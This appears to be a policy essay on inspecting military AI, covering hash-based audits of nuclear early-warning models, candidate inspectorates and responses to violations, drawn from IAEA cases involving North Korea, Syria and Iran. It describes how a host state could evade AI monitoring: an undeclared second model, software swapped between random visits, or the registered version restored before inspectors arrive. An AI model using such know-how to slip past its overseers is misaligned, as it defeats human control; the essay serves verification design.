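Suppose the inspectorate and the host agree to check that the early-warning model reports an attack in fewer than one in 1,000 peaceful situations, and that the operational centre runs the version that passed the test. The promise that no launch order can leave without human approval depends on the separate gate program. The host could show inspectors that program openly, because it contains nothing about how the state detects missiles, and they could then use its hash to check that the same program is in service.

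The audit begins with the host publishing a hash of the complete package of weights, surrounding software and settings. On the same day, the rival's experts publish a hash of a set of sealed tests. This prevents the host from adjusting the model to suit those tests, and the rival from changing them after learning something about the model. The two sides agree on the remaining tests openly.

The rival cannot write realistic radar data without knowing the host's sensors. It could describe situations in ordinary terms, such as a satellite launch in bad weather, and let the host's software turn them into sensor readings. The published hash would have to cover that software too. If the model passed, inspectors would know that it handled the simulated readings, but they would need other evidence that the readings were realistic.

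The tests must include attacks as well as peaceful situations, because a model that never raised an alarm would pass every peaceful test. The host would not want to reveal how many attacks it can detect, so the two sides might require the model to detect only half of the attacks in the tests.

The test also needs a fair pass mark. If it allowed no false warnings in 3,000 peaceful cases, a good model with a true error rate of one in 10,000 would fail about 26% of the time. If it allowed up to two errors in 6,300 cases, the same model would fail only about 3% of the time. A model with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would pass that second test about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the cases are independent.

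The host loads the package onto the jointly checked computer inside a secure room. The computer confirms that the package matches the published hash, opens the sealed tests, runs everything and displays "pass" or "fail". It does not show the individual results, because a rival could use them to learn what the model fails to recognise. The host then keeps or destroys any part of the computer that stored secret data.

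If the model fails, the host can investigate in private and submit a new version. The agreement must limit the number of attempts, because a model with the forbidden error rate would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten fresh tests. Every later update needs a new hash and a new test. The host might want to install an urgent repair immediately and test it within two weeks, but the inspectors could not vouch for the model until it had passed.

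Once the model is in service, inspectors visit the operational centre on randomly chosen days and compare the model's hash with that of the tested version. To cover the time between visits, the host could send them a daily hash of the model's recorded inputs and outputs. On the next visit, the inspectors would choose some of those records, and the joint computer would run the inputs through the registered version. Matching outputs would be evidence that this version, or one that behaved the same way, had produced the recorded assessments.

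### What the audit leaves open

After a year without a mismatch, the inspectors could report that the registered version had passed the agreed tests and that they had found it running every day they checked. Such a report would be closer to the IAEA's conclusion about declared material than to its broader conclusion about a whole country.

The host might have a second, undeclared model that reads the same sensor data in another building. Inspectors could ask where all the data goes, but a complete answer would show an enemy which links to attack. The inspectors would have to rely mainly on staff, purchasing records and national intelligence. Even several years of successful audits would not justify stating that the declared model was the only one.

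The software could also change between visits. Suppose inspectors come on 18 random days a year, the number of inspections that New START allowed. They would almost certainly find an unregistered version used for three months, but would have only about a 29% chance of finding one used for a week. The daily records would help if they were complete, but the host controls whether they are. A rival would worry most about the week of a crisis, when the host might refuse to admit inspectors.

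Finally, neither side can fully trust the hardware. Examining a modern chip completely destroys it, because technicians strip it layer by layer and scan each layer under a microscope. For the joint computer, inspectors can dismantle a random sample of chips and use others from the same batch, which gives them confidence in the batch but not certainty about each chip. The operational machine is harder to check because the host chose it and needs it every day. The host could buy spare machines and let the inspectors choose some to dismantle, but a rival would then learn exactly what equipment the host's warning centre uses.

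## Which institution could run the audits

The institution running the early-warning audit would have to hire the inspectors, guard the joint computer, keep the sealed tests and announce whether the model had passed. It would need a legal right to enter the site, the trust of rival governments, a steady income, and staff who understand both machine learning and missile warning. No organisation has all of this for military AI. Most plans for inspecting AI concern civilian developers, and governments have barely considered inspection in the forums where they discuss military AI.

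### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

Brundage, who later led the study that proposed the four assurance levels, made a qualified case for an "IAEA for AI" in June 2025, during the fighting over Iran's nuclear programme. He thinks such an agency would need enough access to know where the largest data centres are, check that no chips go missing and no model weights leave on a memory stick, and audit the AI systems there against agreed safety and security standards. It would also need a multinational staff and strict professional rules, so that nearly every government trusted it to report only the facts.

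Brundage expects chips to be easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but nine nuclear powers. That comparison overstates the difference, since it matches suppliers with states that already have the finished weapon. Uranium enrichers are a fairer comparison for chip makers. Four companies do nearly all the world's commercial enrichment, so the AI supply chain is still more concentrated, but by a smaller margin.

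Brundage also uses Iran to show what an agency cannot do. Hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran, but the country was bombed anyway. Inspectors could measure enriched uranium but could not establish whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. Brundage calls this a "last mile" problem and expects a similar one with AI. An agency might keep track of the ten largest data centres but not the largest thousand, and it might not notice that a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research. He hopes that trustworthy AI auditors will eventually help.

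Brundage is optimistic about a treaty because almost no government wants AI to escape human control or help terrorists make biological weapons. Governments might therefore agree on minimum standards. They share fewer interests in military AI, because an army does not usually want its enemy's targeting software to work better. Rivals do share an interest in preventing false alarms about nuclear attack, which suggests a much narrower job for a military inspectorate than the one Brundage describes.

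Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, rejects the nuclear analogy. He regards AI as a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon, and prefers rules for particular uses. This is a good argument against one agency for all AI, but a weaker one against a body that checks only warning systems and launch channels, because those are particular uses.

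Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers verification "practically impossible" in technical terms, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), an article on the prospects for an AI counterpart to the IAEA. He argues that developers may keep their most advanced work secret, that AI has a vast number of users, and that the technology spreads quickly, has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into many other systems. Kozyulin was responding to calls for a comprehensive ban, and his reasons are persuasive against one. They do not rule out checking one declared program at one declared site, where the number of users elsewhere does not matter.

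Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated for UN secretary-general, said in September 2026 that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she warned that a third world war would involve both technologies and said the United States and China had to reach an agreement on AI. Taken literally, her analogy would leave the strongest states almost uninspected, because no international agency checks the nuclear powers' arsenals.

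The current secretary-general, António Guterres, has a more detailed plan, but it is mainly for civilian AI. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked the Security Council in November for common methods of evaluating and verifying the risks of the most advanced systems, with independent oversight. He wants a framework within a year, and The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) describes agreed safety measures and a testing regime as possible first steps. For armed forces, he asked instead for negotiations on a treaty about autonomous weapons and a guarantee that only humans decide to use nuclear weapons. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will decide whether to continue the plan.

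### What the IAEA's Statute allows

Under its Statute, the IAEA may apply safeguards, at a state's request, to any of that state's activities "in the field of atomic energy". A government could therefore already ask the agency to examine AI that controls an enrichment plant or monitors a plutonium store, but not to audit an attack drone. The early-warning model is a harder case, because its output bears on nuclear weapons but it processes radar and satellite data. A sympathetic majority on the agency's Board might read the phrase broadly enough to cover the program that guards the launch channel. Member states that disliked the findings could then argue that the audit was unlawful.

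The Statute's rule against furthering any military purpose is another obstacle, because an audit that found faults in a warning model would help its owner fix them.

The agency has worked close to this limit before. Under the Trilateral Initiative, it prepared to monitor plutonium from warheads, and after the Gulf War the Security Council asked it to uncover and dismantle Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Both tasks concerned nuclear material and equipment, so neither is much of a precedent for auditing software that tracks missiles.

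The IAEA's members would have to amend its Statute before the agency could take on military AI in general. Two-thirds of those voting at the General Conference would have to approve the change, and two-thirds of all members, about 120 of roughly 180, would then have to ratify it. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, but the Board still has 35 because too few members have ratified the change. An amendment that took effect would apply to every member, including those that had voted against it, though the Statute lets those members withdraw. Even then, inspectors could enter a military site only if the host state signed a separate agreement, as with nuclear safeguards.

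The Board's voting rules are more attractive. It decides most questions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. However, the outgoing Board fills 13 of the 35 seats, largely with the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and some leading AI states might have to compete for the rest. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not an IAEA member. IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear plants under arrangements that continued after the agency recognized Beijing in 1971, and an agency that tracked chips would need a similar arrangement.

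The IAEA has long experience of keeping secrets, and states may refuse individual inspectors, but refusals can weaken an inspection. In 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced enrichment experts. A state that wanted to hide something in an AI system could likewise reject the few inspectors able to find it.

### What governments have accepted so far

The United States published the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in November 2023, and nearly 60 states have endorsed it. They make a non-binding commitment to test their systems, review weapons for legality, and keep documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. The declaration gives other states no right to see the tests, reviews or documentation. A February 2023 version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, which the November version omits.

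The Netherlands and South Korea started a parallel series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). China and the United States both endorsed the closing statement of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the main document but China did not. Neither signed at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reports that only 35 of the 80 participating states signed the summit's recommendations, which include assessing the risks of military AI in more detail. None of these texts was binding, so fear of legal obligations cannot fully explain the falling support.

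Support has been broader in the UN General Assembly, although the opposition includes countries whose cooperation an auditor would need. In 2024, 159 states voted for the first resolution on military AI and two voted against it, according to HCSS, a think tank in The Hague. In December 2025, 167 states voted for the next one, Resolution 80/58, but the United States, which had supported the first, voted against it, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American explanation that the text might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". If the United States objects to three days of discussion on those grounds, it would presumably object much more strongly to an inspectorate.

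A second resolution demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. The UN recorded 118 votes in favour, nine against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). France, the United Kingdom and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, so they were not rejecting the principle. Their votes suggest that they would rather make such promises themselves than accept them from the General Assembly.

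The discussion took place in Geneva in June 2026, without the United States. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered measures ranging from a ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary exchanges of information. Russia firmly opposed anything binding. India, according to NDTV, insisted that humans must remain responsible for using force and asked for fair access to AI for developing countries. The participants agreed on little except that they should keep talking. South Korea's ambassador proposed that states spend the following months preparing options for the General Assembly. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, only had to write a factual summary for the Assembly's disarmament committee. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchanges could grow into a single permanent forum, but expect the great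 powers' reluctance to make that difficult.

The UN has moved faster on civilian AI. In February 2026 it approved the scientific panel that excludes military uses, and Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026) reports that only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. A companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, also excludes military uses. It met in Geneva in July with delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). In November a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, over American and European objections, as EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports. Russia sponsored the draft, and Коммерсантъ's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) notes that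 it leaves out military AI. Russia is therefore promoting a UN role in civilian AI while resisting binding rules for its armed forces.

### Two more years on autonomous weapons

At the November 2026 review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 128 parties told their expert group to spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that they will not decide whether it will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework until the drafting is complete. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one, but the parties decide by consensus.

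Løvold describes how the mandate shrank during the final night. A proposed binding protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements", and by 3:30 a.m. a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was also gone. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that it contained no clear mandate to negotiate.

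The expert group's working draft relied on national review rather than international verification. According to Bruun and colleagues, the draft had five themes at the end of 2025: a description of the weapons, the application of the laws of war, prohibitions and regulations, other measures to ensure compliance, and accountability. Most of the compliance measures under discussion were ones each state would carry out itself, such as legal reviews, testing and training. Delegates could still add inspections in 2027, but any one of the 128 parties could block them.

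States that want more could negotiate outside the convention, as the supporters of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did. China, Russia and the United States have joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated in the same way could have inspectors, but they would probably have no access to the three armed forces that worry other states most.

### A research centre that all five nuclear powers fund

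The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous research body in Geneva, opened a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in the summer of 2026. Its director, Robin Geiss, said it had received money from Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, 2026). In October the centre announced a forum on military AI for governments, companies and researchers. It is also writing voluntary guidelines for the defence industry and studying how armed groups might misuse AI.

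The United States contributed even though it had voted against Resolution 80/58 and stayed away from the talks in June. A research centre may be more acceptable because it cannot bind anyone. It also cannot inspect anything, and Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. But any first experiments in shared testing would need a host that all five governments already tolerate, and UNIDIR seems to qualify.

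### Comparing the candidates

The table sets out what each possible auditor would bring to military AI.

| Candidate | Legal mandate | Members and voting | Funding | Staff expertise | Protection of secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear activities only, unless members amend the Statute | About 180 states; 35-seat Board, mostly simple majority | Members' assessed shares and donations | Experienced inspectors, few AI specialists | Established rules; hosts may refuse inspectors |
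| New agency | A new treaty | States that ratify it; voting rules open | Probably assessed shares | Recruits everyone from scratch | Treaty could require managed access and information barriers |
| UN body | A General Assembly or Security Council resolution | 193 states voting by majority, or 15 with five vetoes | UN budget or donations | Small secretariat and borrowed experts | New rules needed; many governments might demand the findings |
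| CCW organ | A new protocol | 128 parties, by consensus | Parties' contributions | Diplomats and military lawyers, no inspectors | No inspection rules yet |
| US-China commission | A bilateral agreement | Two states, both of which must agree | Each side pays its own costs | Each side's military and laboratory experts | Good against third countries, but the main rival is in the room |
| Network of national AI institutes | Domestic law and informal agreements | Invited members, by agreement | National budgets | Strongest in testing AI models | Some experience with companies' secrets |

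A new agency would in principle suit the task best, because its founders could write its rules for AI, but it would take years to set up. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953 and its Statute came into force in July 1957. The standard text for comprehensive safeguards took another 14 years. A treaty body can sometimes begin work before its treaty takes effect. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never come into force, yet its preparatory commission runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations. The commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. An AI agency in the same position could develop tests and collect declarations, but it could not enter command centres to inspect the systems there.

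The cost would be modest by military standards. If the agency audited 20 systems a year at the highest assurance level, at an assumed $5 million each, it would spend about $100 million annually, roughly half the IAEA's safeguards budget. Under the UN's present scale of contributions, the United States would pay 22% and China 20%, so the two states with the most to inspect would provide $42 million, and either could severely disrupt the agency's work by paying late. Recruitment might be harder than funding, since AI companies pay specialists far more than international organisations do.

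The General Assembly could create a UN body by majority vote, so neither the United States nor Russia could block it, but it could not force a state to admit inspectors. The Security Council could, but any of its five permanent members could veto an inspection of itself or an ally. A more realistic model is the mechanism through which the secretary-general investigates alleged chemical and biological attacks. It borrows experts from a list that governments supply instead of keeping a large standing inspectorate. The secretary-general used it to send a team to Syria in 2013, with the government's consent. A similar team could examine a strike in which AI reportedly misidentified civilians. Such investigations would do more to uphold the laws of war than to reassure rival states, because investigators would arrive only after the damage.

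A US-China commission could keep its work between two governments and start without waiting for 100 others. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a joint commission in 1972 to discuss compliance with their arms agreements in private. ABC News reports a smaller proposal, made in September 2026, for Washington and Beijing to establish an alert system for AI problems that threaten national security. But a bilateral commission would have nobody to settle a dispute if the two sides read the evidence from an audit differently. It would also leave out Russia, whose nuclear arsenal is far larger than China's.

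National AI institutes have the best testers. Ten members, including Britain, Japan, the United States and the European Union, launched an international network of these institutes in 2024 and have since run joint tests of AI models. China and Russia were not among the ten. The institutes work mainly on civilian models and have no right to enter another country's military sites, so they could develop methods for an inspectorate but not serve as one.

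No candidate suits every purpose. For strategic AI, a commission of the nuclear powers concerned looks most practical, because it needs the fewest signatures and lets each side control who learns its secrets. It could borrow neutral technicians to run the joint computer, which would partly make up for the lack of an outside judge. A UN team would be better suited to investigating harm to civilians, since the affected population has little reason to trust a commission of great powers.

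### From shared tests to reciprocal inspection

Governments could approach inspection in stages, starting with work that reveals no secrets. HCSS argues that different forums can take on complementary tasks, from technical standards to political negotiation. The national institutes might design the tests, UNIDIR might bring in Chinese and Russian experts, and a commission might later negotiate access.

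The first stage would be to develop a shared way of testing. Laboratories in rival countries could run the same test on an openly available model and compare their results, much as the IAEA checks its laboratories by sending them identical samples. If the model's true failure rate were 5% and two laboratories each ran 1,000 independent trials, their results should differ by at most about 1.9 percentage points 95% of the time. A much larger gap would suggest that the laboratories were measuring different things, and they could find out why before any military secrets were at risk.

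American and Soviet scientists did something similar in 1988, when each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They wanted to compare methods of estimating an explosion's size, which their governments had argued about for years. Two years later the governments brought into force a treaty that limited the size of underground tests and provided for on-site measurement.

At the second stage, allies would review one another's systems voluntarily. The IAEA already organises similar reviews for nuclear safety, in which a government invites foreign experts to examine a reactor or a regulator and make non-binding recommendations. NATO members that use the same targeting software could begin by repeating some of each other's tests. Allies may be too reluctant to criticise each other, and a rival would learn little from a favourable review. Inviting one reviewer from a state outside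 the alliance, such as Switzerland, would make the review more credible, though the host would then have to limit what reviewers could see.

Countries that import military AI could also press for audits without waiting for a treaty. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a brief based on her remarks at the June exchanges, Arguello (2026) recommends checking suppliers carefully, making systems auditable and sharing incident reports. She also lists five questions for governments to ask before signing a contract. If several buyers demanded the same test records, the supplier would have a commercial reason to keep them in a common format that inspectors could later use.

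Reciprocal inspections between rivals would come last. They could begin with one narrow claim, one site in each country and the same number of visits for each side. The small program that blocks unsigned launch orders would be a good first subject because a state can show it openly. If those visits went well, audits of the warning models could follow, using the joint computer and sealed tests they require.

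Cold War history partly supports moving in stages. In 1986, at a conference in Stockholm, the Soviet Union agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military exercises on its territory. A year later it accepted the far more intrusive inspections of the INF Treaty. But both decisions resulted from Mikhail Gorbachev's change of policy, so the first may not have caused the second. The Trilateral Initiative completed most of its technical preparation but went no further once the US and Russian governments lost interest.

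Shared tests and peer reviews are therefore unlikely to persuade a reluctant government to admit a rival's inspectors. They could save time if leaders later decided to let inspectors in, because agreeing on tests and training people to run them would take years.

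## What happens when an audit finds a violation

Suppose inspectors visit the early-warning centre and find that the model's hash does not match the registered one. The cause could be an urgent repair that nobody reported, a clerical error or a secret version of the model. IAEA inspectors face the same ambiguity when a plant's nuclear material accounts do not balance, and the agency has a procedure for bringing such anomalies to governments for a decision.

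### From anomaly to Security Council

Inspectors first ask the state for an explanation, which resolves many anomalies. If the answer is unconvincing, the agency can ask for more records, samples or visits, and finally for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine access. According to Fisher and Mayhew's *Safeguards Non-Compliance and the Utility of Arbitration under Safeguards Agreements* (2023), the agency has not invoked its right to special inspections since 1993, when North Korea refused one. Romania had invited a special inspection in 1992 because its new government suspected the previous one of hiding plutonium work.

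Under the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. The Board calls on the state to correct the problem and reports the non-compliance to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. In practice, officials have to judge whether a lapse is serious enough to report, and the Board decides by vote. The Statute's use of "shall" makes each step look more automatic than it is, as the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* points out.

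Neither the Statute nor the standard safeguards agreement defines non-compliance. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, takes it to mean a material breach, the violation of a provision essential to the agreement's purpose. Under paragraph 19 of INFCIRC/153, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, the Board can act without proof of diversion if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Fisher and Mayhew observe that the paragraph, read literally, could cover a country where war keeps inspectors away, so the Board needs some discretion. A state can take other disputes to binding arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19.

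If the state does not correct the problem, the IAEA's Board of Governors can cut off the agency's assistance and ask for supplied equipment back. The General Conference can suspend the state's membership rights. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

### Why inspectors do not give the verdict

The Statute forbids the agency's staff to take instructions from governments, while Board members represent governments and vote on their behalf. This separates questions of evidence from questions of policy, and an AI inspectorate would need a similar separation.

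Suppose inspectors find a mismatched hash on 2% of visits to honest sites, because of unreported repairs, and on 90% of visits to dishonest ones. If the other parties initially thought there was a 5% chance the host was cheating, a mismatch raises that to about 70%. If they started at 1%, it rises only to about 31%. Carlson gives the balance of probabilities as the usual standard in international fact-finding, which the mismatch would meet in the first case but not the second. Inspectors can estimate the two mismatch rates from experience, but it is largely a political question how much to suspect the host beforehand and how much risk to accept.

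If inspectors let their own suspicions of a host state influence a report, the host can dismiss the whole report as biased, and other states have a reason to refuse inspectors entry. Governments that present a vote as a technical result claim more certainty than the inspectors expressed, and they will find it harder to persuade others the next time.

### North Korea

North Korea's comprehensive safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, inspectors soon found that the plutonium North Korea had declared did not match the waste from producing it, which suggested that more plutonium existed. North Korea refused to let the inspectors visit two sites that seemed to store waste. In February 1993 the Director General requested a special inspection. North Korea refused again, and in March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation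 Treaty.

The IAEA Board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April 1993 and referred the case to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. The following year, North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from working out the fuel's history. The Board suspended all aid except medical projects, and three days later North Korea left the IAEA.

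A deal with the United States then froze the plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring from 1994 until December 2002, when North Korea cut the seals and expelled the inspectors. The Board referred the case to the Security Council again in February 2003, and the Council expressed "concern". The Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first reported nuclear test. The inspectors had detected the discrepancy within months. The American deal probably delayed the bomb more than any step in the formal procedure did, although North Korea was later accused of secretly enriching uranium while the deal was in force.

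### Syria

In September 2007 Israel bombed a building in Syria's Deir al-Zor province that it said was a nearly finished reactor. Syria said the site was an ordinary military base, cleared the ruins, allowed IAEA inspectors one visit in 2008 and refused further access. A Washington Institute analysis argued for a special inspection, but the IAEA never requested one. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its Board of Governors reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

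The agency got a definite answer only after President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities cooperated, and the agency excavated the site in August 2026. Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that the agency also found that Assad's government had failed to declare nuclear material and facilities. The Board closed the case on 9 September 2026, 19 years after the bombing, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). Inspectors could still find buried structures after that long, but a software version deleted in 2007 might have left no trace.

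### Iran

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on the same day it closed the Syrian case. The dispute with Iran began over traces of uranium at undeclared sites, which the agency had investigated for years. On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Its resolution, quoted by the Saudi Gazette, used the wording of paragraph 19.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. Iran had declared the plant only one day earlier, and the agency still does not know its exact location, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

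Iran then passed a law halting cooperation. In Cairo on 9 September 2025, it agreed with the agency on steps for resuming inspections, but SpaceWar's *UN nuclear watchdog urges implementation of new deal with Iran* (2025) reports that Iran said its Supreme National Security Council would have to approve any access. Iran also argued that its safeguards agreement had no rules for sites that had been bombed and were still under threat. That November it declared the Cairo arrangement void. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and brought more strikes on nuclear facilities.

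In September 2026, the IAEA Board voted 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, explains that the referral required a separate resolution from the finding, which was by then 15 months old. The Board had taken the same two steps in Iran's earlier case, in September 2005 and February 2006, according to the advocacy group NIAC.

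By November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed sites. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power station in the previous quarter. The uranium they can no longer account for would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Four Western governments told the Board that nothing technical prevented the inspectors' return. Iran's ambassador replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

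Iranian officials accuse the agency of bias, and critics say the June 2025 finding served as a pretext for war. The critics' claim has some support, since the bombing began within a day of the vote and the United States had co-sponsored the resolution. But Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered preparations for the attack in November 2024, so the vote probably did not cause the attack, though it may have made it easier to justify.

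Days after the bombing began, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi said that inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon and that nobody should attack nuclear facilities. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) likewise argues that a finding of non-compliance does not prove that a secret weapons programme exists, and that people should distinguish the staff's technical work from the Board's politics.

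This defence of the inspectors is fair, but it would not reassure the next host. An AI inspectorate would know the location and layout of a warning centre, and its host would remember that Iran was bombed after an inspection finding. Hosts would want strict limits on what inspectors could record, and probably a promise from the other parties not to attack inspected sites.

### Timely warning when a change takes minutes

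The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long it would take to turn nuclear material into weapon components, which ranges from about a week to a year, so that governments have time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a wider margin. Brundage explains that it was meant to keep Iran about a year away from a weapon so that diplomats would have time to negotiate.

An operator who has already prepared a new version of a warning model could load it in minutes. Inspectors who came on 18 random days a year would take nearly three weeks, on average, to arrive. Governments would then need time to act. In 1993 the Security Council took 40 days to respond to the IAEA Board's finding on North Korea.

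Inspectors cannot expect to give warning before someone changes the software, but they might give warning before the host can rely on the change for something dangerous, because much of the surrounding work is slower. For example, connecting an early-warning model to a launch channel could require new equipment, new permissions, revised procedures and trained crews, which might take weeks or months. Lowering the model's alarm threshold requires none of this, so no schedule of visits would give useful warning of it.

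States could also slow down some changes. The program that blocks unsigned launch orders could sit in read-only memory behind a seal that sends a signal when someone opens it. The other side would then know within minutes that somebody might be replacing the program. This would not work for the model, which needs frequent updates. An agreement could require 48 hours' notice of ordinary updates and allow urgent repairs without notice, but a state that wanted to cheat would call its change urgent.

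A host could also quickly restore the registered version of the software before inspectors arrived, so they would have to rely on the daily records of what the model had done. A gap in those records should itself count as a finding, much as paragraph 19 lets the Board act when the agency cannot verify a state's material.

### What the other parties could do

If an inspectorate could only declare a state compliant or in violation, it would have to overreact to small lapses or ignore them. Governments have not agreed on a scale of responses for military AI. The table shows one possible scale.

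| Response | Suitable finding | Who could decide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | A clerical error or an unreported repair | Inspectorate | The host can repeat the lapse |
| Repeat audit | A failed test or a doubtful explanation | Inspectorate | The system may stay in use for weeks |
| Suspension of the system | An unexplained change to the software | Governing body | The host may depend on the system |
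| Notice to other parties | Refused access or missing records | Head of the inspectorate | May expose a weakness or cause alarm |
| Reciprocal withdrawal | Continued refusal to cooperate | Each of the other parties | Both sides lose information |
| Sanctions | A serious and deliberate violation | Security Council, or states acting alone | Vetoes and the host's economic power |

The first two responses impose little burden, and a host that had made an honest mistake would have little reason to refuse them. Suspension is harder because a nuclear-armed state will not switch off its missile warning system. It would have to go back to the last version that passed an audit or to a system without AI, and the agreement should require it to keep such a fallback ready.

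A state can respond to a violation by withdrawing its own cooperation without anyone's permission, but threatening to do so works better than doing it. After Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, the United States stopped giving it treaty data and notifications and revoked Russian inspectors' visas. Russia did not return to compliance, and each side knew less about the other than before.

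The IAEA's own penalties work only against a state that values IAEA aid or membership, and North Korea gave up both. An AI agency would probably have even less to withhold from a major power.

### Vetoes and the strongest states

Russia and China voted against referring Iran to the Security Council, where either can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The referral imposed no sanctions, but according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), it required the Director General to keep sending his reports to the Council.

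The 2015 deal with Iran was designed to prevent a veto from protecting a violator. If a party complained of a serious violation, earlier UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto would bring the sanctions back rather than block them. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025 and regard the sanctions as back in force. Iran, Russia and China say its use was illegal. Even when a voting rule restores sanctions on paper, powerful states can still decline to enforce them.

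By 2023, the IAEA had reported six states for non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. None was among the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, whose voluntary safeguards impose few obligations they could violate. Those five are also the permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto sanctions against itself. For violations involving military AI, the most realistic penalty for these states is losing access to one another's AI systems, which would deter only a government that valued the access.

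### Accountability to victims

All these responses address broken promises between states. A family bombed by mistake has a different claim, that an armed force broke the laws of war. A state could run an unregistered targeting model for a year without harming anyone unlawfully, or it could pass every audit and still destroy a school because an officer approved the target without checking it.

Additional Protocol I requires a state that violates the laws of war to pay compensation where the case demands it, but gives victims no international court in which to claim it. Victims who sue in national courts often cannot find out how the military chose the target. In 2022, however, a Dutch court held the Netherlands liable for bombing a compound in Afghanistan in 2007 because the government had not produced enough evidence that the compound was a military target.

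If a strike involved AI, the most useful records for a court would be:

- the version and settings of the software at the time;
- the system's recommendation, the data behind it and any confidence score;
- who approved the strike, what that person saw and for how long;
- the estimate of how many civilians were nearby;
- earlier incident reports and legal reviews.

The earlier reports could show what commanders knew. In Kwik's example of drones confused by a pattern on clothing, the first deaths might be an unforeseeable accident. If headquarters had already received several reports of the same error, a court could ask why the drones were still flying.

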